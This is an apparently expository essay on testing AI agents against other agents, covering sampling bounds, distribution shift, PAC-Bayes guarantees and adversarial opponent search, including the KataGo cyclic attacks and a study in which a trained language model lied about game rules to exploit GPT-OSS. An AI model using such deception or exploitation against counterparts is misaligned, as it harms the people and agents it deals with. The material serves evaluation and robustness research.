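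The lowest score is the one to use for a worst-case claim, but only about the opponents in the test. It also proves that at least one failure exists. Nydegger's lowest score, 158, disproves any claim that Nydegger always gets at least the 200 points that two constant defectors would each earn. Duplicating an opponent or changing how common it is doesn't affect the minimum. Adding a new opponent can lower it but never raise it, so, apart from noise, the true worst case can't be better than the minimum from a small test. As with the contest scores, comparing the minimum with what a best response would earn helps to separate bad play from a difficult opponent.

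None of these summaries would have shown that Downing decided who won the tournament. To see that, a reader needs the full table of 225 scores. A developer who expects a different mix of counterparts can also use the table to recalculate the mean, look up the worst case within a smaller class of opponents, or remove one opponent and see whether the winner changes. If the tester also publishes a table of conduct, the developer can check whether an agent broke its promises to everyone or only to the opponents that were easiest to exploit.

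## What random sampling of opponents can guarantee

To extend an average score to untested opponents, a tester needs some link between them and the tested ones, and random sampling provides one. If the tester draws opponents independently from a distribution P, the results limit how low the focal agent's average, or how high its failure rate, can plausibly be over the whole of P. These limits don't depend on how many opponents P contains, so a hundred draws are as informative about a distribution over all 2^1023 plans for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma as about a distribution over a few thousand.

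### Bounds on an average and on a failure rate

Hoeffding's bound covers averages. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the tester draws n opponents, then with 95% confidence

> average over P ≥ observed average − √(ln 20 / (2n)).

The 20 comes from the 5% risk of error, which is one in 20. With 100 opponents the margin is 0.12, so an agent that averages 0.70 in the test averages at least 0.58 over P. Halving the margin takes four times as many opponents, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000.

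The margin grows with the range of possible scores. Totals in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma can range from 0 to 50, so the margin for 100 opponents is 6.1 points. Tit for tat can't score below 9 or above 30 against any opponent, so its margin is only 2.6 points. The tester has to take this range from the rules, not from the scores in the sample.

A different bound is better for rare failures. If a share f of the opponents in P would cause a failure, the chance that n independent draws include none of them is (1 − f)^n. For a 1% rate and 300 opponents this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no failure in 300 opponents can therefore put the rate under 1% with 95% confidence. In general,

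> f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

With no failures among the 300, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. Hoeffding's bound gives a limit of 7% on the same evidence. A single failure would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%.

The usual textbook error bars are unreliable here. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many results follow a bell curve, and they shrink to zero width when a test finds no failures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that a run of all failures or all successes doesn't establish that the probability of success is exactly zero or one. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and many tests against other agents have far fewer opponents than that.

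Both bounds hold only if the opponents are drawn at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions, but a list of opponents that designers wrote by hand isn't a random sample from any population, and neither is the set that ZSC-Eval picks for variety. A program that generates a new persona from each random seed does meet the condition, although P is then only the distribution of personas that the program produces.

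The tester must also finalize the focal agent before drawing the opponents. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 300 opponents and releases one that never failed. Any of the 20 could have been a bad version that passed by luck, so the limit on the released agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. Even 2% is too low if the developer rewrites the agent between tests, as the contest teams could.

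### Why more games don't replace more opponents

Twenty opponents playing 500 games each produce 10,000 games. If no game contains a failure and the tester treats every game as an independent draw, the failure rate appears to be below 0.03%.

But whether the system fails may depend entirely on the opponent. It might fail in every game against opponents that know a certain trick and never against the rest. After the first game against each opponent, the other 499 add no information, so the tester has made only 20 draws. Twenty draws without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, more than 450 times the first figure.

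Repeated games do help if an opponent causes the failure only occasionally. If an opponent causes it in 1% of games, a single game has a 1% chance of revealing it, while 500 games have a 99.3% chance. The extra games give the tester more information about the 20 opponents in the sample, but they don't increase the number of opponents sampled.

Most cases fall somewhere in between, and Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for them. They write about tasks, but it works equally well for opponents. With M opponents and N games against each, the variance of the overall average is

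> (τ² + s²/N) / M,

where τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between opponents and s² is the average variance of a single game. More games shrink only the second term. In their simulated example, 20 tasks have success rates drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the agent attempts each task 20 times. The standard error (the typical error of the average) is 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gives 0.025. By the formula, the smaller figure is about what 400 different tasks with one attempt each would achieve. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would still leave an error of about 0.065. If new opponents cost little, a tester who wants a good average should therefore play each one once.

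Real benchmarks show differences of the same size. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. Some newer benchmarks already include this correction. *FinalityBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial transactions that may not yet be final, has 14,445 graded episodes but calculates its error bars from 276 independent units. One system's rate of exactly correct results is 85.4%, with an interval from 79.9% to 90.2%.

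Rule variations need the same treatment. If 300 opponents play under six wordings of the rules and a failure depends only on the wording, the tester has at most six independent draws. Even if the tester chose the wordings at random and saw no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

### Opponents that share a base model

Suppose the 300 opponents are language-model personas that all run on three models. If the tester draws the personas and models at random and sees no failure, the 1% limit holds for new personas on those three models in the same proportions. It doesn't extend to a fourth model. If a failure depends only on the base model, for example because one model words its offers in a way that confuses the focal agent, the tester has tried only three cases. With no failures in three randomly drawn models, the share of models that cause failure could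 still be as high as 63%, and with none in ten, it could be as high as 26%.

Even these figures are valid only if the tester picked the models at random, and most testers pick popular ones. That may not matter much if nearly all real counterparts run on a few known models, because the tester can then include all of those models and sample only the personas.

If opponents on one model behave somewhat alike but not identically, a standard formula gives the number of independent opponents that would produce an equally precise average:

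> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the results of two opponents. The best measurements of ρ come from studies of language models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the same 1,000 items and checked whether they made the same mistakes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would get past about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, which made 21 judges worth about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 was worth about two.

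These correlations are between judges' mistakes, so they may not hold for opponents that bring out the same failure. There is some evidence from games, though. Ballestero and colleagues also asked their questions without rewarding matching or differing, and two copies of each of the 16 models still matched more often than two people did. Models that matched more in this condition also tended to match more when they were rewarded for differing.

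A tester can at least calculate the effect of an assumed correlation. If 300 opponents consist of 30 personas on each of ten models, and their results have a correlation of 0.5 within each model and none between models, the average is about as precise as one from 300/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19, independent opponents. Putting 19 into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate, because the formula assumes fully independent draws.

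### When real counterparts follow another distribution

Everything so far concerns P, the distribution the tester drew from. Let Q now stand for the distribution of counterparts the agent meets in use, rather than for a class of counterparts as it did earlier. A limit on the failure rate under P implies a limit under Q only if the two distributions are related in some known way. The limits below also assume that the agent behaves the same in tests as in use.

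One measure of the difference is total variation distance. For any group of counterparts, compare its share of P with its share of Q. The largest gap over all possible groups is the distance. If it is 0.1, then

> failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + 0.1,

and a 1% limit becomes 11%. The rate can really get that high. Somebody could take a population with a 1% failure rate and replace a tenth of it, all harmless counterparts, with ones that cause the failure every time.

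Another assumption is that no counterpart is more than five times as common under Q as under P. Each counterpart's contribution to the failure rate can then grow at most fivefold, so a 1% limit under P becomes a 5% limit under Q. The table compares the 95% confidence limits under the two assumptions for tests that found no failures.

| Opponents tested | Limit under P | Q within 0.1 of P | No counterpart over five times as common |
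|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10.01% | 0.05% |

Testing more opponents keeps lowering the figures in the last column, but those in the column before it never fall below 10%. A developer who can promise only that the populations are "90% the same" soon gains almost nothing from further testing.

Either assumption is hard to justify with data. Comparing the populations by category, such as buyers and sellers or the models they run on, can only understate the difference. Both populations might be half buyers and half sellers even if every buyer in the market uses a negotiating tool that no test opponent had. Wang and colleagues consider the gap between test partners and real partners a central weakness of existing evaluations. They compare seven kinds of test partner and judge that only three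 can follow the distribution met in use: human players, hand-written specialists and their own generated partners. Their formal statement of the problem also assumes that Q gives every possible real partner or group of partners an equal chance of turning up, which would be true of few real markets.

No multiplier exists for kinds of counterpart that never occur in P, because no multiple of zero equals their share of Q. If such kinds make up 3% of Q, they could add three percentage points to the failure rate, and more draws from P would never reveal it.

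Ruling this out requires an assumption about how new kinds of opponent resemble old ones. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) shows that a fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best response when the partner's type is unknown. The paper also gives a guarantee for unseen types, but it requires that similar types act similarly and have similar goals, and that every possible type is close to one used in training. The agent must also infer its partner's type fairly accurately from the partner's actions. A counterpart that behaves like all the others until it uses one particular trick doesn't fit these conditions well.

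### Counterparts who choose whom they deal with

Q may also depend on the focal agent. Suppose 1% of counterparts know how to talk a shopping agent into refunds it shouldn't give. They deal with the agent 20 times a month, while the others deal with it once. Every 100 counterparts then produce 119 dealings a month, 20 of which are failures, so the failure rate per dealing is 17%. A test that drew counterparts at random and played each one once would have correctly estimated a failure rate of 1% per counterpart.

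Repeat dealings can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Agent A gives improper refunds to 1% of counterparts, but the amounts are small and those counterparts return 5 times a month. Agent B gives them to 0.5%, but the amounts are large enough that those counterparts return 50 times a month. B looks twice as safe in a random sample of counterparts, but in use about 20% of B's dealings go wrong, compared with about 5% of A's.

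These figures assume that nobody else learns the trick. Honest counterparts can also change Q by leaving. If half of them find the agent tiresome and go elsewhere, a 1% failure rate rises to about 2% with no new exploiters. Selection sometimes lowers the failure rate, since people looking for an easy target may avoid an agent known to be hard to cheat.

This problem arises when the focal agent's weaknesses affect which counterparts it meets, or when a counterpart remembers earlier deals and acts differently in the next one. A counterpart that reacts to the agent during a deal doesn't cause the problem, because its reactions are part of the policy the tester drew.

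To calculate Q in advance, the developer would need to know which counterparts can exploit the agent, how much they gain and how quickly others will find out. A developer who knew all that would have little need for the test. Where this kind of selection is likely, looking for the exploit directly is often more useful than estimating how many people know it today.

### A bound for a robot that learns from its partners

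The bounds above require opponents that the developer did not use to train or tune the agent. This is a problem when opponents are scarce, as human partners are. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let a developer use the same opponents for training and for the guarantee, but the margin is wider. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) used such a bound for robots in unfamiliar environments.

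Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, applied the idea to unfamiliar partners. Their robot sees only its own position, actions and rewards. From these it builds a compact internal description of what its partner is doing now and of how the partner changes its behaviour between rounds. With cost scaled to run from 0 to 1 and N training partners, their bound is

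> average cost over P ≤ average cost with the N partners + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

Here δ is the accepted risk of error, for example 0.05. KL measures how far the robot's descriptions of its partners have moved from a standard starting point that doesn't depend on data. It is meant to penalize fitting the training partners closely.

Parekh and Losey tested the bound in a simulated pursuit game. The partner hides somewhere on a circle, and the robot has ten time steps to get as close to it as possible. Between rounds, the partner moves around the circle by a fixed step of up to half a turn in either direction. They trained the robot with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners, three times for each number. They then froze what it had learned and measured its cost with 1,000 partners drawn from the same distribution.

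The measured cost stayed below the bound in all four cases, and both fell as the number of training partners rose. Parekh and Losey show the gap in a chart but don't give figures or state the confidence level. The formula shows that the bound can't have been tight at 95% confidence. The table compares the smallest amount the bound can add to the training cost (its value when KL is zero) with Hoeffding's margin for the same number of partners kept out of training.

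| Partners | Least the PAC-Bayes bound can add | Hoeffding margin with untouched partners |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With 10 partners, the bound still allows a robot that performed perfectly in training to have an average cost of almost half the maximum. The check with 1,000 partners has a Hoeffding margin of only 0.04, so it is much better evidence about this robot than the bound. Testing on new partners is better when they are easy to produce, as in a simulation. PAC-Bayes is more useful when a developer has 40 partners and needs them all for training.

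The proof also seems to have a gap. The KL term covers the robot's descriptions of its partners, but the bound doesn't account for the networks that produce those descriptions and choose the robot's moves, which were trained on the same partners. *PAC-Bayes Control* avoids the problem by applying the KL term to the parameters of the policy itself. Parekh and Losey's experiment is therefore better read as showing that the formula held in one simple game than as confirming a general guarantee. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) later improved the theory in another respect, by accounting for the dependence between successive moments in a robot's experience, and reports bounds low enough to be informative on several control tasks.

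Parekh and Losey also tested the robot with partners from outside the training distribution. They asked people online how they would avoid the robot and turned the answers into four new kinds of partner, one of which always moves to the point on the circle opposite the robot. The training partners had all moved by a fixed step whatever the robot did, so P contained no partner that tried to get away. The robot's rewards dropped when it met the new partners, then recovered over the next 1,000 rounds because this time it was allowed to keep learning. The bound applies only to a robot that has stopped learning.

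## Searching for the opponent that does the most damage

A tester who expects counterparts to look for an agent's weaknesses can look for them first. The usual method is to freeze the focal agent, so that it stops learning, and train an opponent against it. The opponent's reward is its own score, which in a zero-sum game is the focal agent's loss. After training, the tester freezes the opponent too and records the damage in new games, since the best training record may be partly due to luck.

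Freezing the focal agent simplifies the search. An agent that never changes is effectively part of its opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the opponent. The best policy this training could find is a best response, the policy that gets the opponent the most reward against this one agent.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be the value of the game to the focal agent, meaning its average result if both sides play perfectly. Then

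> exploitability of p = v − (the lowest V(p, q, r) over all opponents q).

The opponent that produces the lowest result for the agent is a best response to p. If the two seats differ, as they do in poker, testers average the results over both. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can reduce the agent's result below v.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, v is 0. Suppose the focal agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what four opponents would earn per round.

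| Opponent | Opponent's average |
|---|---|
| Always scissors | −0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Half rock, half paper | 0.125 |
| Always paper | 0.25 |

Always playing paper is a best response, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. A tester who had found only the half-and-half opponent would report 0.125, and one who had tried only rock and scissors would have found no weakness. No opponent gains more than a best response does, so any opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability. An upper bound requires a reason to think that no other opponent does better. Here the reason is that there are only three moves to check, and mixing them just averages their results.

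### Poker, where some exact answers exist

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has roughly 10^14 decision points, and researchers have computed exact best responses in it. The no-limit version has around 10^160, too many to compute one exactly.

In 2016, Lisý and Bowling introduced local best response, an approximation for no-limit poker. It works out which cards the frozen agent is likely to hold from the agent's betting so far, looks a short way ahead and picks the move with the highest estimated value. It normally estimates that value by assuming the players will only check or call for the rest of the hand.

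In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced the rule of thumb with a neural network that learns from play, and combined it with a deeper search. On the frozen agent's turns, the search predicts the agent's move from its own policy instead of assuming good play. The method isn't specific to poker, so they could use it in other games too.

They first tried it on agents whose exact exploitability was known. The table shows the results for three very simple agents in limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, summed over both seats.

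| Frozen agent | Local best response | Learned best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Moves at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response does very well against the agent that always calls, which behaves as the rule of thumb assumes. Against the random agent it finds only 65% of the possible damage, while the learned opponent finds 90%. Timbers and colleagues also tested more sophisticated agents in seven small games, including cut-down versions of the board game Scotland Yard, and the learned opponents found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the possible damage. Learned opponents can therefore come close to the maximum, at least in games small enough for it to be calculated exactly.

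The results for Slumbot, a strong no-limit program, are less reassuring. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout, it won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, slightly more than the 750 a player loses by folding every hand. When Lisý and Bowling let it only check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won about five times as much, 3,763, probably because its rule of thumb works worst early in a hand. With the same restriction and a shorter list of bets, it won 4,020.

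Without any such restriction, the learned opponent won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the newer and more general method found less than a third of the damage that a hand-tuned method had already found. Someone who ran only the learned search would then have greatly underestimated Slumbot's exploitability, although 1,259 would still have been a correct lower bound.

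### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Go has around 10^170 decision points, and its best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to attack KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download. The opponent could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's move in any position. It started from random play and practised first against older, weaker versions of KataGo, then against newer ones that searched further ahead before each move.

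The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer rules. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The team then patched KataGo so it couldn't pass when passing might change the result, and trained an opponent against the patched version.

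The second opponent exploits a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until the opponent is one move away from capturing the whole group. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. If both players play each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94.

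The attacker loses to most amateur Go players. This makes the result more useful as a test, because losing to a stronger opponent would only have shown that KataGo can still improve. KataGo's record against strong players did not predict how it would do against this weak one.

The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the opponent had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. So a developer can't rely on keeping its agent private if attackers can practise on a similar one.

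KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. The new versions did well against the original opponent, but Wang, Gleave and their colleagues retrained that opponent, and it then won 47% of games against a version from May 2023.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on hand-picked positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. Newly trained attackers beat all three. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

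| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
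| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. A human who had learned to counter one of them would have little trouble with the rest, but what KataGo learned from one version carried over poorly to the next.

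The defences did help against known attacks. Each program in the arms race quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time, given a moderate amount of search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. That suggests a defence might eventually work if somebody could produce many different attacks with little computing. Tseng and colleagues think other training methods, which use a wider population of opponents, are also worth trying. Still, the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into its target. These results stop in May 2024, so they don't cover later versions of KataGo.

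The arms race also shows that a developer proves little by patching an agent until it beats every opponent in the test set. The ninth program had beaten them all, but a new search still found a way to beat it.

### Training opponents against language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to language models playing Trust-and-Split, a mixed-motive game. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand (rock, paper or scissors), and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests. The players see each other's hands before the next round.

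Two honest players average 50 points each per round when they always give the coins to whoever values them more, compared with 27.5 for two greedy players who always claim all ten.

Piche and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own score against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one, and its reward kept rising while GPT-OSS's fell. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. In one example the researchers examined, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the other player might be lying.

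The same approach worked on GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, but that was a single training run, which cost about $300 in access fees. Both models are now old and ran at low reasoning effort, so a current model that thinks for longer might well catch such a crude lie. As in Go, though, an opponent didn't have to be more capable than its target to beat it.

The researchers then tried to train an agent to be harder to exploit. Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes the training signal so that an agent takes the other player's interests into account. When the agent has recently been doing well, training reinforces moves that help the other player, and when it has been doing badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. The agent usually learns something like tit for tat. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents had trained to maximise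 the two players' combined score, and the greedy agents only their own.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
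| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A player who claims all ten coins every round gets at least five whatever the other player does, which guarantees it an average of at least 27.5 points. Against greedy agents, the cooperative agent scored 10 points below that and the Advantage Alignment agent only 1.3 points below.

But those greedy agents had learned by playing copies of themselves, so they hadn't looked for weaknesses in this agent. Piche and colleagues therefore froze the Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new opponent against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS. The new opponent never found a way to exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. It had little to gain from greed, since the table shows that a greedy opponent gets 30.0 points a round from this agent, while another Advantage Alignment agent gets 41.6.

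This is better evidence of robustness than good scores against a fixed list of opponents, but it comes from one family of models in two-player games. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the method on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed output. Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee, which they say is hard even to define outside zero-sum games.

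All of these searches assume that the focal agent has stopped learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied agents that are still learning. In opponent shaping, one agent acts to influence what another learns over a series of games. Their language-model agents steered learning opponents into patterns of play that left them open to exploitation. The experiments used one small model and two-player games with two moves per player, so they show only that this can happen. But a developer whose agent keeps learning from its interactions can't rule out such steering by testing a frozen copy.

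### Why the opponent that gains most may not provoke the worst conduct

In a zero-sum game, the opponent that gains most also hurts the focal agent most. In mixed-motive games these can be different opponents, and neither necessarily brings out the agent's worst conduct. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat shows the difference.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Tit for tat's total | Times tit for tat defects |
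|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates for nine rounds, then defects | 32 | 27 | 0 |
| Always defects | 14 | 9 | 9 |

The opponent in the first row is a best response to tit for tat. A search that rewards opponents for their own score would settle on it, and the tester would see tit for tat miss out on 3 points in the last round and never defect. Against the opponent that always defects, tit for tat defects nine times and scores 21 points less than the 30 that full cooperation would bring, a loss seven times as large. But the search would discard that opponent because it earns less than half as much as the first one.

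The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split. The opponent trained against the Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, so its games would mostly show the agent's cooperative behavior. The greedy opponents earned less, but they triggered the agent's punishments and left it with its lowest score. Nobody trained an opponent to reduce the agent's score even if that meant reducing its own, and such an opponent might have pushed the agent's score below 26.2.

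A search for high-scoring opponents can also miss how an agent treats trusting ones. Piche and colleagues ran a simpler game without messages, in which players divide hats, books and balls. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134 points against opponents that always cooperated, while those opponents averaged 102.7. When two Advantage Alignment agents played each other, they averaged 109.8 each. An opponent trained to maximise its own winnings will tend to stop trusting an agent that takes advantage of trust, so the tester may never see the problem, even though trusting customers may be the ones a developer most needs to protect.

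Testers who care about conduct should therefore reward the opponent for provoking bad conduct. In Trust-and-Split, they could give the opponent a point for every false statement the focal agent makes about its hand, since the program can check each statement against the true hand. Open-ended negotiation requires a judge to decide what counts as a lie. If the judge is another language model, the opponent may learn to draw out harmless remarks that the judge wrongly labels as lies, so the tester has to read the transcripts before trusting the score.

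### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors at random, except that if its opponent's first ten moves match a particular sequence, it plays rock for the last ten rounds. An opponent that knows the sequence can play it, then switch to paper and win ten points. Every opponent that doesn't play the sequence averages zero, so an opponent's score during training doesn't show whether its opening is close to the right one. A search that tries 10,000 of the 3^10 = 59,049 possible openings has only a 17% chance of including the right one. A tester who can read the agent's code would find the weakness almost immediately.

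Real weaknesses are rarely so well hidden, but searches still miss them. In the Go arms race, three of the nine attackers did fairly badly against the programs they had trained to beat, so those programs could have looked like successful defences at the time. But the ninth attacker beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The separately trained attacker also missed a weakness. It won only 4% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits, while the ninth attacker won 42% against the same program with 16 times as much search.

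More computing isn't always what a stuck search needs. Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs built like DeepMind's AlphaZero, and at first their opponents won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then trained in stages, starting with a version that did almost no search and gradually increasing it, and the win rate rose to around 90%. (Wang, Gleave and colleagues read the same results as 90% without search and 65% at the full setting.)

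A short search can also misrank agents by how exploitable they are. In a tiny version of poker, Timbers and colleagues compared an agent that always folds with one that played a partly finished approximation of perfect strategy. Their exact exploitabilities were almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the learned opponent took longer to exploit the second. A tester who stopped early would have called the second agent much safer. It might be safer in practice if attackers have limited resources, so the effort needed to find a weakness is worth reporting as well as its size. But that effort can fall quickly once somebody publishes the method.

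The opponent's access to the agent and its range of actions also limit the search. KataGo's attackers could query its network as often as they liked, while a tester who pays for every message to a commercial model may manage only one training run, as with GPT-5 nano. The opponents in Trust-and-Split could only send one message per round and ask for coins. They couldn't hide instructions in an attached document, as a real counterpart might, or spend weeks building trust. Withstanding every opponent in this game therefore doesn't show that an agent could withstand those tactics.

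"We found no way to exploit it" means little without the search budget, the level of access to the system, the actions the opponent was allowed to take and the reward it was pursuing. Even with those details, the result doesn't put a limit on the failure rate, because the thousands of opponents tried during a search are not a random sample of any population.

A tester can judge how strongly a failed search suggests safety by running the same search on an agent with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues did this with their simple poker agents and found it especially useful while developing the method. A developer could similarly train a copy of a language model to give in to a particular trick, then check whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted weakness, its failure to find a real one is poor evidence of safety. If it finds the planted weakness but none in the original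 model, the developer has some reason to believe that the original has no weakness that is equally easy to find and reachable with the same moves. The developer would need a proof to rule out weaknesses against every counterpart in a class.

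## What can and cannot be proved about every counterpart

In some games, it is possible to prove how well a policy will do on average against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third averages zero against anyone, because any move the opponent makes is equally likely to win, lose or tie. Zero is the value of the game, and game theorists call a policy that guarantees a game's value against every opponent a minimax policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) dates the theorem to 1928.

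### A guarantee for poker

In the original 2015 version of that paper, Bowling and colleagues computed a near-minimax policy for two-player (heads-up) limit hold'em. Their program had two players repeatedly play each other, and on each pass through the whole game, each player shifted towards the choices that would have done better in hindsight. The program made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days on a cluster, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core.

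"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calculates a best response to its finished policy, meaning a strategy that wins as much as possible against it. Averaged over the two seats, the best response wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. So no opponent can expect to win more than this from the policy, even though it was never tested against most of them. The proof comes from the best-response calculation and would hold however the program had found the policy.

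The guarantee applies to average results, and luck can outweigh a difference this small. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect adversary who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million hands, the policy would still have about a one in 20 chance of being ahead.

The calculation also shows that the value of the game, meaning the dealer's advantage under perfect play, is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is because, against any opponent, the policy wins at least the lower amount on average as dealer and loses at most the higher amount from the other seat.

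Such a calculation is infeasible for a language model that haggles in English. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) allows about 6 × 10^18 possible messages of only four tokens.

Even when a worst-case guarantee can be proved, it may be worth little if the players' interests partly agree. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defecting guarantees 10 points, and no policy can guarantee more, because a counterpart that always defects holds anyone to 10. Tit for tat guarantees only 9, but it earns 30 with a counterpart that also plays tit for tat, while always defecting earns 14. A developer who chose the policy with the best guarantee would raise the minimum score by one point but lose 16 points with that counterpart.

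### From tested opponents to mixtures of them

A tester who can't cover every opponent can still prove something about mixtures of the tested ones. Suppose focal policy p scores at least v on average against each of the opponents q₁ to q_k under rules r. A new opponent picks one of them at random before the game, choosing q_i with probability w_i, and plays it to the end. Then

> V(p, the new opponent, r) = w₁V(p, q₁, r) + … + w_kV(p, q_k, r)
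>
> ≥ w₁v + … + w_kv = v.

The result holds for any probabilities, so it also covers a counterpart that studies the focal agent in advance and picks the most damaging opponent on the list. The tester has only estimated scores, so v should be a lower confidence limit that holds for all k opponents together.

The proof fails if the new opponent can switch during the game. For example, a focal agent might cooperate in round one of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, then repeat its counterpart's first move for the other nine rounds. It would score 30 against always cooperate, 9 against always defect and 30 against tit for tat, so v would be 9.

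The opponent could instead start as always cooperate and switch to always defect if the focal agent cooperates in round one. The focal agent then earns 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. Each of this opponent's moves is one that a tested opponent would have made in that round, but the sequence never came up in the tests. The agent's score of 3 therefore isn't an average of any scores the tester measured.

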